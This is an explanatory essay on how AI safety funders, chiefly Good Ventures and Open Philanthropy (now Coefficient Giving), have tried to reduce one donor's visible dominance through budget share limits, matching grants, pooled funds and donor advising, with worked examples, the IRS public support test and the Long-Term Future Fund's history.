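# How AI Safety Funders Have Tried to Reduce Their Visible Dominance

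## Why one donor's share of AI safety funding became a problem

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. The work ranges from laboratory experiments on models to advice for legislators. Much of the work outside the AI companies depends on philanthropy, and most of that money has come from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Over the past few years the couple, their advisers, other donors and the grantees themselves have tried to change this by limiting how much of a budget one funder supplies, recruiting more donors, sharing grant rounds and setting up pooled funds. The couple's main adviser also changed its name. Some of these steps spread the money or the decisions, while others mainly reduce visible dominance, which is how much outsiders see one funder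 behind a field or an organisation, whatever its true share.

### The donors and their advisers

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the work-management software company Asana. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they started their foundation, Good Ventures. In *Our Story*, they describe an early conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell as a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent with iodised salt, and they wondered how many other problems were like that. Their search for such problems became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker and adviser to donors. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying the new name better reflects its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). With its help, Good Ventures has given away more than $5 billion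 to address problems including malaria, lead poisoning, pandemics and AI.

Open Philanthropy chose most of the grants that Good Ventures funded. For a time Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. The two were never fully separate, though. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Moskovitz described himself as chair at Open Philanthropy, a board observer at the AI company Anthropic and an early donor to OpenAI. He also said that he had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but had lacked the time to argue his side while he ran Asana. He probably stepped down as Asana's chief executive mainly to concentrate on AI.

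Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, is the best-known independent donor in the field. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds and whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as its sole Funder. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* says its tailored advice is for people who give more than $1 million a year. The projects it recommends include some that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full and some that can take money only from certain donors, such as those from a particular region. Longview makes its own recommendations but also receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant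 of $15,162,840 for operating costs.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for funding charitable projects, puts AI safety giving in 2025 at about $409 million for Coefficient Giving, $60 million for Longview and $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These organizations' funders also overlap more than they used to, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second Funder at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

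### Why policy groups care who pays

Money is fungible when a dollar is equally useful whichever donor it comes from. Donations for mosquito nets are fungible, because a net stops mosquitoes whoever paid for it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to new donors that Coefficient Giving published weeks before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, argues that policy work is different because a group's funding sources affect its positioning and influence.

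Think tanks offer judgement to people who cannot readily check it. A legislator's aide with one afternoon for a bill will not redo the analysis, so she will ask who wrote it and who paid for it. If she distrusts the donor's politics, she will give the brief less weight. Two equal grants can therefore pay for the same amount of staff time but produce very different amounts of influence. If one donor funds twelve groups that all reach the same conclusion, an aide who notices the common donor will treat them as closer to one opinion than twelve, even if each group came to its view honestly. A donor's share of the whole field therefore matters, as well as its share of each group's budget.

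Open Philanthropy's own examples were that right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders, and that a group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European ones. The first example applied to Open Philanthropy's own funding, since Moskovitz has been a large donor to Democratic campaigns.

The argument calls for some caution because it appeared in a pitch to people able to give $250,000 a year or more, and anyone recruiting donors has an interest in telling them that their dollars count for extra. Open Philanthropy also gave no measurement of how much influence a group loses because of its funder. The claim is credible, though, because it was partly an admission against interest. Open Philanthropy was telling readers that its largest partner was the wrong source of money for some good groups.

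A later decision also suggests that funders think audiences care where money comes from. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity business, they will normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can tie their AI policy grants to a stake in the businesses that policy would affect. According to the foundation's page on the arrangement, investments of hundreds of millions of dollars are expected before the end of 2027.

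The word "identifiably" matters in Open Philanthropy's argument because a conservative audience has to be able to see the conservative donor. Adding a second name to the funders' page would satisfy a literal reading of the argument, even if the same people still picked the grantee. This makes it a better argument for more named funders than for more independent decisions, which need a separate justification.

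### Dependence, shared error and concealment

People who object to the concentration often run three complaints together. Each has its own victim and its own remedy.

A grantee that gets most of its budget from one donor must shrink or close if that donor leaves, and its staff know this. Its director may therefore leave out of next year's plan any work they think the donor would dislike, even if the donor never asks them to. To fix this, the group needs enough money to survive on from other donors who would not all leave together. Disclosing the donor's name does not make the group less dependent.

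When the largest grantmaker in a field misjudges applicants, they may have nowhere else to go. Coefficient Giving's appeal gives an example from its time as Open Philanthropy. It had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and in 2025 it was still catching up. Its staff were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that started in 2023, had been making independent grants in the meantime. They also thought it very likely that there were high-impact gaps other philanthropists could fill. More donors help with this problem only if they bring independent judgement, because donors who all follow one adviser will repeat that adviser's mistakes.

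Concealing a donor wrongs the audience, who cannot allow for the influence of a donor they do not know about. The most serious accusation of this kind is astroturfing, which means passing off a campaign that a few people pay for as the spontaneous movement of many. The charge requires both a small number of funders and a pretence. A think tank that lists Open Philanthropy as its main funder and publishes under its own name is therefore not astroturfing, however large the share, but a letter from "worried parents" that a hired firm wrote is, even if five unrelated donors paid for it. An organization can end the concealment by disclosing its donors, without finding new ones.

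Critics and grantees both make bad arguments when they confuse these complaints. A critic who shows that one foundation supplies 90% of a group's budget has shown dependence, but if the figure came from the group's own website, it is evidence against concealment. A grantee makes a similar mistake when it answers a charge of dependence by pointing to its disclosure page. Press and political attacks on AI safety groups have included all three complaints, sometimes within one article.

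### Source, selection and name

Funding can be concentrated at three levels: source (whose money it is), selection (who chooses the grants), and name (who appears as the funder). Concentration often rises or falls at all three together, but it doesn't have to.

The Larkspur Institute, a hypothetical think tank, has a budget of $2 million a year. Good Ventures gives $1.8 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and small donors give the other $200,000. The institute's funders' page credits Open Philanthropy with the large gift. The director worries about one funder's visible dominance and wants to replace half of the $1.8 million. She could do this in three ways.

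Open Philanthropy might introduce her to a retired software executive, who gives $900,000 under his own name because its staff recommended Larkspur. Good Ventures might instead pay $900,000 into a pooled fund, whose managers independently decide to grant it to Larkspur. Or a donor with no connection to any of them might read Larkspur's reports and send a cheque.

| Where the $900,000 comes from | Source: Good Ventures' share of the budget | Selection: share that Open Philanthropy chose | Name: share listed under Open Philanthropy |
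|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A donor whom Open Philanthropy advises | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| A pooled fund, with Good Ventures' money | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| An unconnected donor | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The last column shows what outsiders see, and it is identical for all three remedies. Someone who reads only the funders' page cannot tell whether the money came from the executive, the pooled fund or the stranger. Yet the executive's gift does little to reduce shared error, and the pooled fund leaves Larkspur exposed if Good Ventures loses interest in the field.

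These figures simplify who chooses the grants. An executive who can refuse a recommendation shares in the choice, so 90% overstates Open Philanthropy's control in his case. The size of the overstatement depends on how often such donors refuse. An adviser and a foundation can also share the choice. For years Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures paid for them, so it was easy to think that Open Philanthropy made the decisions. In 2024 Good Ventures showed that it could decide too.

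### What the main donor said he wanted

That June, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and, by default, stop expanding into new causes in the near term. The exits made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that each new cause and sub-cause took its leaders significant time and energy, that rapid growth had stretched them too thin, and that they wanted fewer strategies on which they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It hoped that other donors would fund some of what it dropped and that the fields would end up with a wider base of funding.

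A small field can get nearly all of its income from five percent of a very large donor's giving. In 2024, Good Ventures did not plan to fund some subjects, such as research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. He argued that more donors would steady these fields directly and reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent dealing with its disproportionate size. An October 2025 update reversed the decision on digital minds, and Good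 Ventures also became open, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

Moskovitz commented under Berger's post that Good Ventures' position as sole funder was getting in the way of diversified funding and "creating a variety of second order problems". He had felt that more funders were on their way when FTX appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, became a major donor to the same causes. After FTX collapsed, he became fixated on the lack of other funders. He had wanted them since before the exits, so he did not invent the idea in 2024 to soften bad news. In an earlier comment, he had said that he would love to discover new large funders for work on existential risk.

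Moskovitz's account of how much reputation mattered changed. He first agreed with a commenter who suggested that some grants hurt the couple's public standing, or were "weird" in ways that harmed them otherwise, and he added that the wider movement was harmed too. Work on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety is about conscious machines turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one possible route to catastrophe. He withdrew his agreement after readers took him to mean that public relations explained everything. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limits, and tighter ones than capital. He had also talked about reducing his "attack surface", and explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate where each boundary lay.

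One commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker to fund unusual projects, then tell critics that the choice of grants was out of its hands. Moskovitz replied that he had once suggested this himself and that his team had rightly called it naive. As an example, he said the couple had funded a group in 2019 for unrelated work, and the group later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many residents blamed the couple, although Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little. This single case from local politics, told by the man who was blamed, is better evidence of what Moskovitz believed than of whether intermediaries protect donors in general. If donors are blamed for whatever their intermediaries support, he would gain little by giving through another organisation, and would instead need other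 donors to fund the work and to explain and defend it themselves.

His own organisation had not always acted on that wish. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, complained in the same thread that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged his attempts to build grant programmes for additional funders. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it, agreed that they had recently lost valuable time, and accepted much of the responsibility.

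Open Philanthropy does not seem to have been hiding its dominance, since it told prospective donors in print that it and Good Ventures made up a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. A donor can publish every grant and still want others to share the cost, the work and the blame, so seeking co-funders is not in itself evidence of concealment. Stronger evidence would be a "new" donor whose money came from Good Ventures without disclosure, or an apparently independent gift that Open Philanthropy's staff had picked. Finding either would require tracing where the money came from and who selected the grant, because the funders' page lists only the funder's name.

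## Limits on one funder's share of a grantee's budget

A grantee that worries about relying on one donor can cap the share of its budget that comes from that donor. This cap directly reduces dependence, because the group still has some income if its main donor leaves. However, the group may have to turn down money it could use well.

### Who sets the limit

Grantees often set the limit themselves. In its October 2025 appeal to new donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. A group that has reached its limit can take roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. Open Philanthropy described this as an implicit match. Nobody has to promise to match donations, because Good Ventures is already willing to give more than the grantee's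 policy allows.

Sometimes the grantmaker sets the terms. Open Philanthropy said it had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, and Jaan Tallinn has made some of his pledges conditional on what others give. In a formal match, the grantmaker states the ratio, usually with a maximum and a deadline, and can decline to renew. A limit the grantee sets for itself is less binding, because its director can waive it in a bad year without outsiders knowing, unless she has published the policy.

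It matters who chose the limit, because only the grantee loses money by it. A grantee that turns down half a million dollars to stay independent probably expected the money to do some harm. A grantmaker that refuses to fund more than half of a budget saves money, so the grantee cannot easily tell whether the grantmaker wants more funders in the field or just wants to spend less on this group.

Open Philanthropy's report is second-hand evidence about what grantees want. It did not name the grantees or say how many had a policy of limiting one funder's share of their budget.

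### What a limit does to a budget

Suppose a grantee wants its main funder's grant, G, to make up no more than a fraction c of its budget, and it gets R dollars from everyone else. The budget is G + R, so the rule is G ≤ c(G + R). The largest grant the grantee can accept is therefore cR/(1 − c), and its largest possible budget is R/(1 − c). Each extra outside dollar lets the main funder add c/(1 − c) dollars.

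At a limit of 50%, a group can accept one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it receives from others. A group with $3 million from others can accept $3 million from Good Ventures and spend $6 million. If a new donor gives another $1 million, Good Ventures can add $1 million too, bringing the budget to $8 million. But if an existing donor withdraws $1 million, the group can keep only $2 million from Good Ventures, and its budget falls by $2 million to $4 million.

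| Limit on the main funder's share | Extra dollars unlocked by each outside dollar | Largest budget with $3 million from others | Cut in that budget if others give $1 million less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | $4 million | $1.33 million |
| 50% | $1 | $6 million | $2 million |
| 67% | $2 | $9 million | $3 million |
| 75% | $3 | $12 million | $4 million |
| 90% | $9 | $30 million | $10 million |

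A strict limit therefore gives smaller donors more power than their gifts suggest. In the 50% example, a donor who gives $1 million supplies a sixth of the $6 million budget, but the budget falls by a third if he leaves. A director who used to avoid projects that Good Ventures might dislike could start avoiding projects that this donor might dislike. She can reduce this pressure by keeping reserves, or by measuring the main funder's share over several years so that one bad year doesn't force her to return a grant.

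The implicit match also works only while the limit is what constrains Good Ventures' grant. Suppose the same group, with $3 million from others, can usefully spend only $5 million. Good Ventures gives the missing $2 million, which is below the $3 million ceiling. If a new donor then gives $1 million, Good Ventures can cut its grant to $1 million and leave the budget unchanged. The new gift replaces Good Ventures' money dollar for dollar, although it also reduces Good Ventures' share from 40% to 20%. That may satisfy a donor who wants the group to be more independent, but one who gave because he expected the group to grow has reason to feel misled, so he should ask beforehand what Good Ventures will do if he doesn't give.

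A sudden limit would badly hurt a group that already depends on one donor. The hypothetical Larkspur Institute has a $2 million budget, with $1.8 million from Good Ventures and $200,000 from others. If it adopted a 50% limit immediately, it could accept only $200,000 from Good Ventures and would have $400,000 to spend. To keep its present budget, it would need $1 million from others, five times what it raises now. Its director would do better to lower the limit in stages. With the budget still at $2 million, an 80% limit would require $400,000 from others and a 65% limit would require $700,000, so she could see whether new donors were arriving before committing to 50%.

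### The public support test in US tax law

American charities also have a legal reason not to rely too heavily on one private donor. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and private foundations face stricter rules. Many charities qualify as public by passing a test that the IRS explains in its *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025).

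A charity passes the public support test if at least one-third of its total support comes from government bodies, the general public and other public charities. It measures this over the current tax year and the four before it. A large gift from one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. In applying the 2% limit, the charity must treat a donor, the donor's spouse, certain other relatives and the entities they control as one person.

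A charity that falls short of one-third can still qualify with 10% if the facts and circumstances show broad public backing. For example, it has to explain whether it continuously and genuinely tries to raise money from the public, and whether its board represents the public's interests.

A charity might receive $50 million over five years, with $40 million from one foundation and $10 million from many small donors. Only $1 million of the foundation's money, 2% of the total, counts as public support. The charity's public support is therefore $11 million, or 22%, so it fails the one-third test and has to rely on the 10% fallback. If it fails that test too and has no other basis for public status, it becomes a private foundation.

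The test sets a looser limit than the one many AI safety grantees are said to want. If one foundation supplies a fraction f of the support and nobody else gives more than 2%, public support is (1 − f) + 0.02. That is at least one-third when f is at most about 69%, and at least 10% when f is at most 92%. Larkspur, at 90%, would have public support of 12% and would need to argue its circumstances. New charities don't have to report the calculation until their sixth year, so they can rely almost entirely on one foundation until then, though the IRS advises them to track their percentage from the start.

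The foundation could instead put the same $40 million into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity that sponsors the account is the legal giver. The 2% limit does not apply to gifts from publicly supported charities, so if the sponsor is one, the whole $40 million counts and public support rises from 22% to 100%. The money still originally came from the same foundation, which may have recommended every grant.

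| Who gave the $50 million | Largest original source's share | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation gave $40 million directly; small donors gave the rest | 80% | 22% |
| The same foundation gave $40 million through a donor-advised fund; small donors gave the rest | 80% | 100% |
| Ten unrelated private donors gave $5 million each | 10% | 20% |

The last case shows the opposite error. Each of the ten donors can count for only $1 million, so the charity has just $10 million of public support and fails the one-third test, even though no single donor dominates it. The IRS uses this percentage to sort charities into tax categories, and it is a poor guide to how much one donor matters.

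Under an older IRS ruling, the 2% limit still applies to money from a public charity if the original donor expressly or impliedly earmarked it for the recipient. Common practice distinguishes earmarking from recommending a grant through a donor-advised fund, because the fund's sponsor has the legal right to refuse the recommendation. Nonprofit Issues' *What if our charity doesn’t meet the one-third public support test?* says that gifts from these funds count in full as the sponsor's, and suggests that a charity short of public support ask its founders to open such funds and give through them. It also warns that Congress or the IRS will probably change the rule.

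The IRS has considered doing so. In *Notice 2017-73* (2017), it asked for comments on several possible rules for donor-advised funds. According to the accounting firm EY (2017), one rule would have made a charity treat money from such a fund as coming from the donor who funded it, and another would have treated all anonymous gifts as coming from one person. Under the first rule, the charity in the example would drop back to 22%.

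The IRS and Treasury have not made the change. In October 2025, EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) reported that the agencies had left the project out of their plan for the year and that it was unclear whether they would continue with it. The 2025 instructions still exempt gifts from publicly supported charities from the 2% limit.

Donors use these accounts for many reasons, so a grant from one is not evidence that anyone meant to get around the test. Still, a high public support figure does not rule out that a think tank depends on one family. The public may inspect the charity's return, but the IRS tells the charity not to file its list of donors above the 2% line with it, so the list stays in the charity's own records.

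### The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

One formal match, for a grantee that was itself a grantmaker, is fairly well documented in public. EA Funds collects donations from supporters of effective altruism and distributes them through several funds. Its Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017, when few others made grants for AI safety. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000.

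By 2023 the fund had close ties to Open Philanthropy that a share limit would not have covered. Most of its money had come from other donors, according to EA Funds, so it already met the "minority" standard. But its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy, as did Max Daniel, who chaired a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head. Open Philanthropy had also covered EA Funds' entire operations budget over the previous year.

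This closeness affected grant decisions, according to the head of EA Funds. Several fund managers had told him that they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views, which both he and the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought unnecessary. He hoped that separation would make the managers feel less beholden, make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and let EA Funds back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. He wanted EA Funds to be "legibly independent", meaning that outsiders could also see its independence.

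The two chairs agreed to step down, and the head of EA Funds would meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months, it would give the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, and it made the Infrastructure Fund the same offer. It would not match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such gifts could make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors. The exclusion was a sensible precaution, but it also removed the matching incentive for the donors who could most easily have filled the funding gap.

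At two to one, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of all the matched money. If a fund had raised most of its income elsewhere, the match could have increased Open Philanthropy's share while it lasted. The match gave the fund more independence by letting outside donors determine how much of Open Philanthropy's money it received. Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of outside donors who thought the funds worth supporting, and that people shouldn't necessarily read it as a strong endorsement. She added that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's own portfolio. A donor who gave $1 therefore moved $2 from projects Open Philanthropy would have picked to projects the fund's managers would pick. Whether the donor gained or lost by this depended on whether they trusted the managers.

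The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were confident that they could usefully spend $1 million a month. They expected donations of about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, and calculated that another $213,000 a month from the public, once matched, would close the gap. But they overlooked the $3.5 million cap on Open Philanthropy's contribution. Reaching $6 million over six months would have taken at least $2.5 million from others, about $500,000 more than they had calculated. EA Funds also expected to spend much more of its time fundraising and to reject some promising applications.

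Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had used up the whole $3.5 million match by 21 December 2023, which took at least $1.75 million of eligible gifts. The managers had expected $720,000 over the full six months. The match explains only part of this result, since some of these donors would surely have given anyway and December is a strong month for charities. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million by the same date, with about six weeks left.

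Open Philanthropy kept paying for EA Funds' overheads. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $602,000 in January 2025, which Open Philanthropy (2025) said was mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. A grant like this doesn't determine which projects a fund supports. But EA Funds would have had to find another source for the salaries if Open Philanthropy had stopped, so it was only partly separate from Open Philanthropy.

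The fund later became much smaller. Manifund puts its giving in 2025 at $1.2 million, roughly what its managers had thought they could spend in five weeks in 2023. When it closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it gave in 2025, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The record therefore doesn't support the explanation that the fund lost its main backer and ran out of money. At least by the end, a lack of money was not what limited its giving.

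Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave other reasons for closing it. He noted that many more grantmakers work on AI safety now than in 2017. He doubted that a lack of time to evaluate grants was the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thought that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of the work they fund. He and the other managers also had competing projects that they felt were more valuable. He warned that his colleagues might disagree with parts of his account. He did not cite the match as a reason. It had ended more than two years earlier, and nothing in the record shows that it led to the closure.

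Another of Parikh's reasons does concern independence. The fund was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had merged with EA Funds. The two organisations listed greater centralisation among the trade-offs when they announced the merger. Some of the unusual grants Parikh liked, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy advocacy, created legal work or reputational risk for CEA. Over time he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider. He called this a reasonable trade-off for CEA, but he no longer wanted to make it himself. The fund's managers had been deferring to a funder in 2023, but three years later the constraint came from the organisation that housed them. Checking a funder's share of the budget against a limit would not have revealed it.

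The managers decided to spend about three-quarters of the remaining money on existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through a new shared grant round. They used the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with a new full-time team. EA Funds gave the successor a new name because the old fund's reputation reflected the judgement of people who were leaving.

### How a share limit fails

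Sometimes no second donor appears. A group that keeps to its limit anyway loses staff, and those who remain still work in a field that one donor dominates. Researchers whose experiments others can repeat have less reason to refuse money above the limit than policy analysts do.

If a new group has no outside income, R is zero, and any limit below 100% reduces the largest allowed grant to zero. Taken literally, the limit would forbid the group's first grant unless another donor gave at the same time. A sensible policy would apply the limit only from a few years after the group's launch, much as the IRS lets new charities wait until their sixth year to report their public support.

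If every grantee adopted a 50% limit, the field would shrink unless other donors gave far more. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, while the other funders with a figure in Manifund's table gave roughly $157 million combined. If those were the only donors and every grantee limited Coefficient Giving to half its budget, Coefficient Giving could have given no more than $157 million, and some $250 million would have gone unspent or to other causes. This estimate is rough because Manifund's figures are often best guesses and count some money twice, and the table omits governments and many individual donors. Still, a limit that is quite reasonable for one well-known think tank could do great harm if every grantee had to follow it.

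A limit can also appear to succeed when some of the second donor's money comes from the same source as the first's. Suppose Larkspur gets $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Its funders' page would show an even split. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in that round, and Tallinn the rest. If Larkspur's grant had the same mix, about $460,000 of it would be Moskovitz's, and he and Tuna would be the source of 73% of the institute's budget. The actual share could be higher or lower, because Moskovitz and Tallinn need not split every grant in the same proportion.

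A grantee can base its limit on whose money it receives, whichever organisation sends the cheque. The IRS similarly counts a donor, their spouse and the companies they control as one person, but it does not trace money given through a public charity back to the original donor. Larkspur would have to ask each intermediary how much of a grant came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and a pooled fund may only be able to give an average. Even this stricter limit would not cover the $900,000 that the retired software executive gives on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, because the money is his own.

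## Advising other donors to fund the same field

Coefficient Giving looks for donors like the hypothetical retired software executive in the Larkspur example. Its partnerships team gives free advice to people who want to make their own grants. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

Karnofsky (2018) wrote in *Update on Partnerships with External Donors* that Open Philanthropy hoped eventually to work with many donors and to inform far more giving than Moskovitz and Tuna could do alone. Open Philanthropy spent its first decade mostly helping the couple give, and began to work with other donors in earnest in 2024.

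### From a list of grants to a gift

Donors have to give enough to justify the staff time spent advising them. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* put the usual minimum at $1 million a year. By October 2025, the organization was inviting AI safety donors who gave $250,000 a year. The next month, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that there was no firm minimum.

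Coefficient Giving's staff find out what a donor cares about and draw up a custom list of grants. According to its *Custom grant portfolios*, donors receive these recommendations monthly, quarterly or yearly, and staff choose from the hundreds of opportunities they assess each year. Some candidates apply for funding directly. In *Request for proposals*, a 2024 call for work on AI governance, Open Philanthropy asked applicants for permission to share their materials with other funders and told them that agreeing would make funding substantially more likely.

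A donor can ask a funder's staff to evaluate a grant, explain the field or introduce experts. Some donors want more help. Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys* describes a donor interested in global health who attended eight sessions with staff and outside experts. Staff then recommended a set of grants, which they would manage on the donor's behalf.

The donor then accepts or refuses each recommendation. A donor who accepts can pay the grantee directly or have Coefficient Giving handle the contract, payment and reporting. The grantee can list the donor as its funder. Open Philanthropy generally left such grants out of its public database because it did not want to take undue credit for other people's money or have the grants confused with Good Ventures' own. Those are fair reasons, but an outsider who checked both the database and the grantee's list of funders could easily have missed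 Open Philanthropy's role in the grant.

### How much of the choice belongs to the donor

Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that its other donors, taken together, did not act on most of its recommendations. Each donor was typically interested in only a narrow subset, and most had other advisers too. So the executive in the Larkspur example probably has a real say.

However, refusals correct only one kind of mistake. The donor can reject a weak group that the staff recommend, but he may never hear of a strong one they overlook. Suppose the staff consider 100 groups and recommend ten, and he funds three. He has refused 70% of the recommendations, but the staff had already screened out 90 groups. To find a good group among those 90, he needs a second adviser or his own research.

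Something like this happened with the 2024 call for proposals, which by October had drawn more applications than the staff could handle. The staff raised the bar for further investigation and acknowledged that they would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken forward. Donors who relied on the staff to find grants probably lost the chance to see those proposals, even if they had money to spend. A shortage of staff time at one adviser can therefore limit what many donors fund.

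### Where a multiple of two to five would come from

Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal funding in the field. Marginal funding goes to the least valuable grants that Good Ventures is still willing to make, so a grant five times as cost-effective as those might still be no more cost-effective than Good Ventures' average grant.

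Coefficient Giving offers four reasons, two of which could produce such a multiple. One is that Good Ventures declines some excellent grants. Suppose it funds everything within its scope that does at least one unit of good per dollar. A group outside its scope that could do four units per dollar would still need money, so the first outside donor to find it would get a multiple of four.

The value of a dollar can also depend on who gives it. A conservative think tank might do one unit of good with a dollar from Good Ventures and two with a dollar from a conservative, because its readers trust it more when conservatives fund it. If the think tank also limits Good Ventures' share of its budget, a gift from another donor can let it accept more from Good Ventures. Suppose instead that the group does two units of good with a dollar from either donor, and each outside dollar brings in one from Good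 Ventures that would have done one unit elsewhere. The outside dollar then adds 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 units.

The remaining reasons are good arguments for giving to AI safety, but they don't explain why another donor's dollar would be worth a multiple of Good Ventures' dollar. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' next dollar is worth more too, so the ratio need not change. If the hope is that new donors will correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots, they have a reason to give without its advice, or with someone else's.

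The multiple should fall as more donors arrive and fill the best funding gaps. It also drops to one when a gift replaces Good Ventures' money, because the donor has in effect paid for the next grant on Good Ventures' list. Open Philanthropy admitted it did not yet have clear principles for handling this risk, beyond being upfront with donors about the risks and safeguards in specific cases.

The range of two to five is the adviser's own estimate, and the adviser gave no calculation that a donor could check. A precise calculation may not be possible. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less illuminating when the goal is something like reducing the chance of global catastrophe, and that in those cases the organization relies more on qualitative comparisons and rankings. The range also describes the grants that staff can recommend, and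 donors choose only some of them.

When Good Ventures passes over a grant for reasons unrelated to its quality, a donor without those reasons can often do more good per dollar than Good Ventures does with its last dollar. The size of this advantage is harder to trust, because whether it is twofold or fivefold is a judgement made by staff who want more donors.

### Matching the donor to the grantee

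An adviser who knows many donors can match each group with a suitable one, such as a right-of-center group with a right-of-center donor, or a group working on European policy with a European donor. Coefficient Giving said that its AI safety work typically involved advising donors on their own giving, instead of creating central pooled funds, because groups needed suitable funders. Its staff had also found that some groups wanted funders who didn't have Coefficient Giving's connections to AI companies.

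Matching projects with other donors can bring in money, but it is limited by the number of good proposals. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff said that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though it later became more open to such work. The staff regularly recommended that work to other donors instead. They said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that good proposals were scarce. After years of searching, they had found only a few that met their standard.

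One critic replied that the staff didn't know most of the people who could do good work on the right. If so, recruiting more conservative donors would not solve the problem as long as the same staff decided which conservative groups were worth funding. A conservative adviser with different contacts might help more.

Supporters of matching can argue that it broadens the coalition behind AI safety. A conservative who spends his own money has a reason to learn the subject, and he may know legislators who would not take a call from Moskovitz. He can object if the group he funds strays from its purpose, and keep funding it if Good Ventures stops. Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most of the partners were not part of the effective altruism community, although she was speaking of partners in every cause, not just AI.

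Sceptics can argue that advising other donors puts a suitable donor's name on an existing plan. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* says that it serves Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff". Coefficient Giving therefore knows what its largest client will fund and what gaps remain when it advises a new donor. It can then look for someone whose politics or nationality suits a particular gap. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Leverage our team of experts to maximize your impact* offered its services to donors "aligned with our values", so its clients were likely to accept much of the plan before they saw a list of grants.

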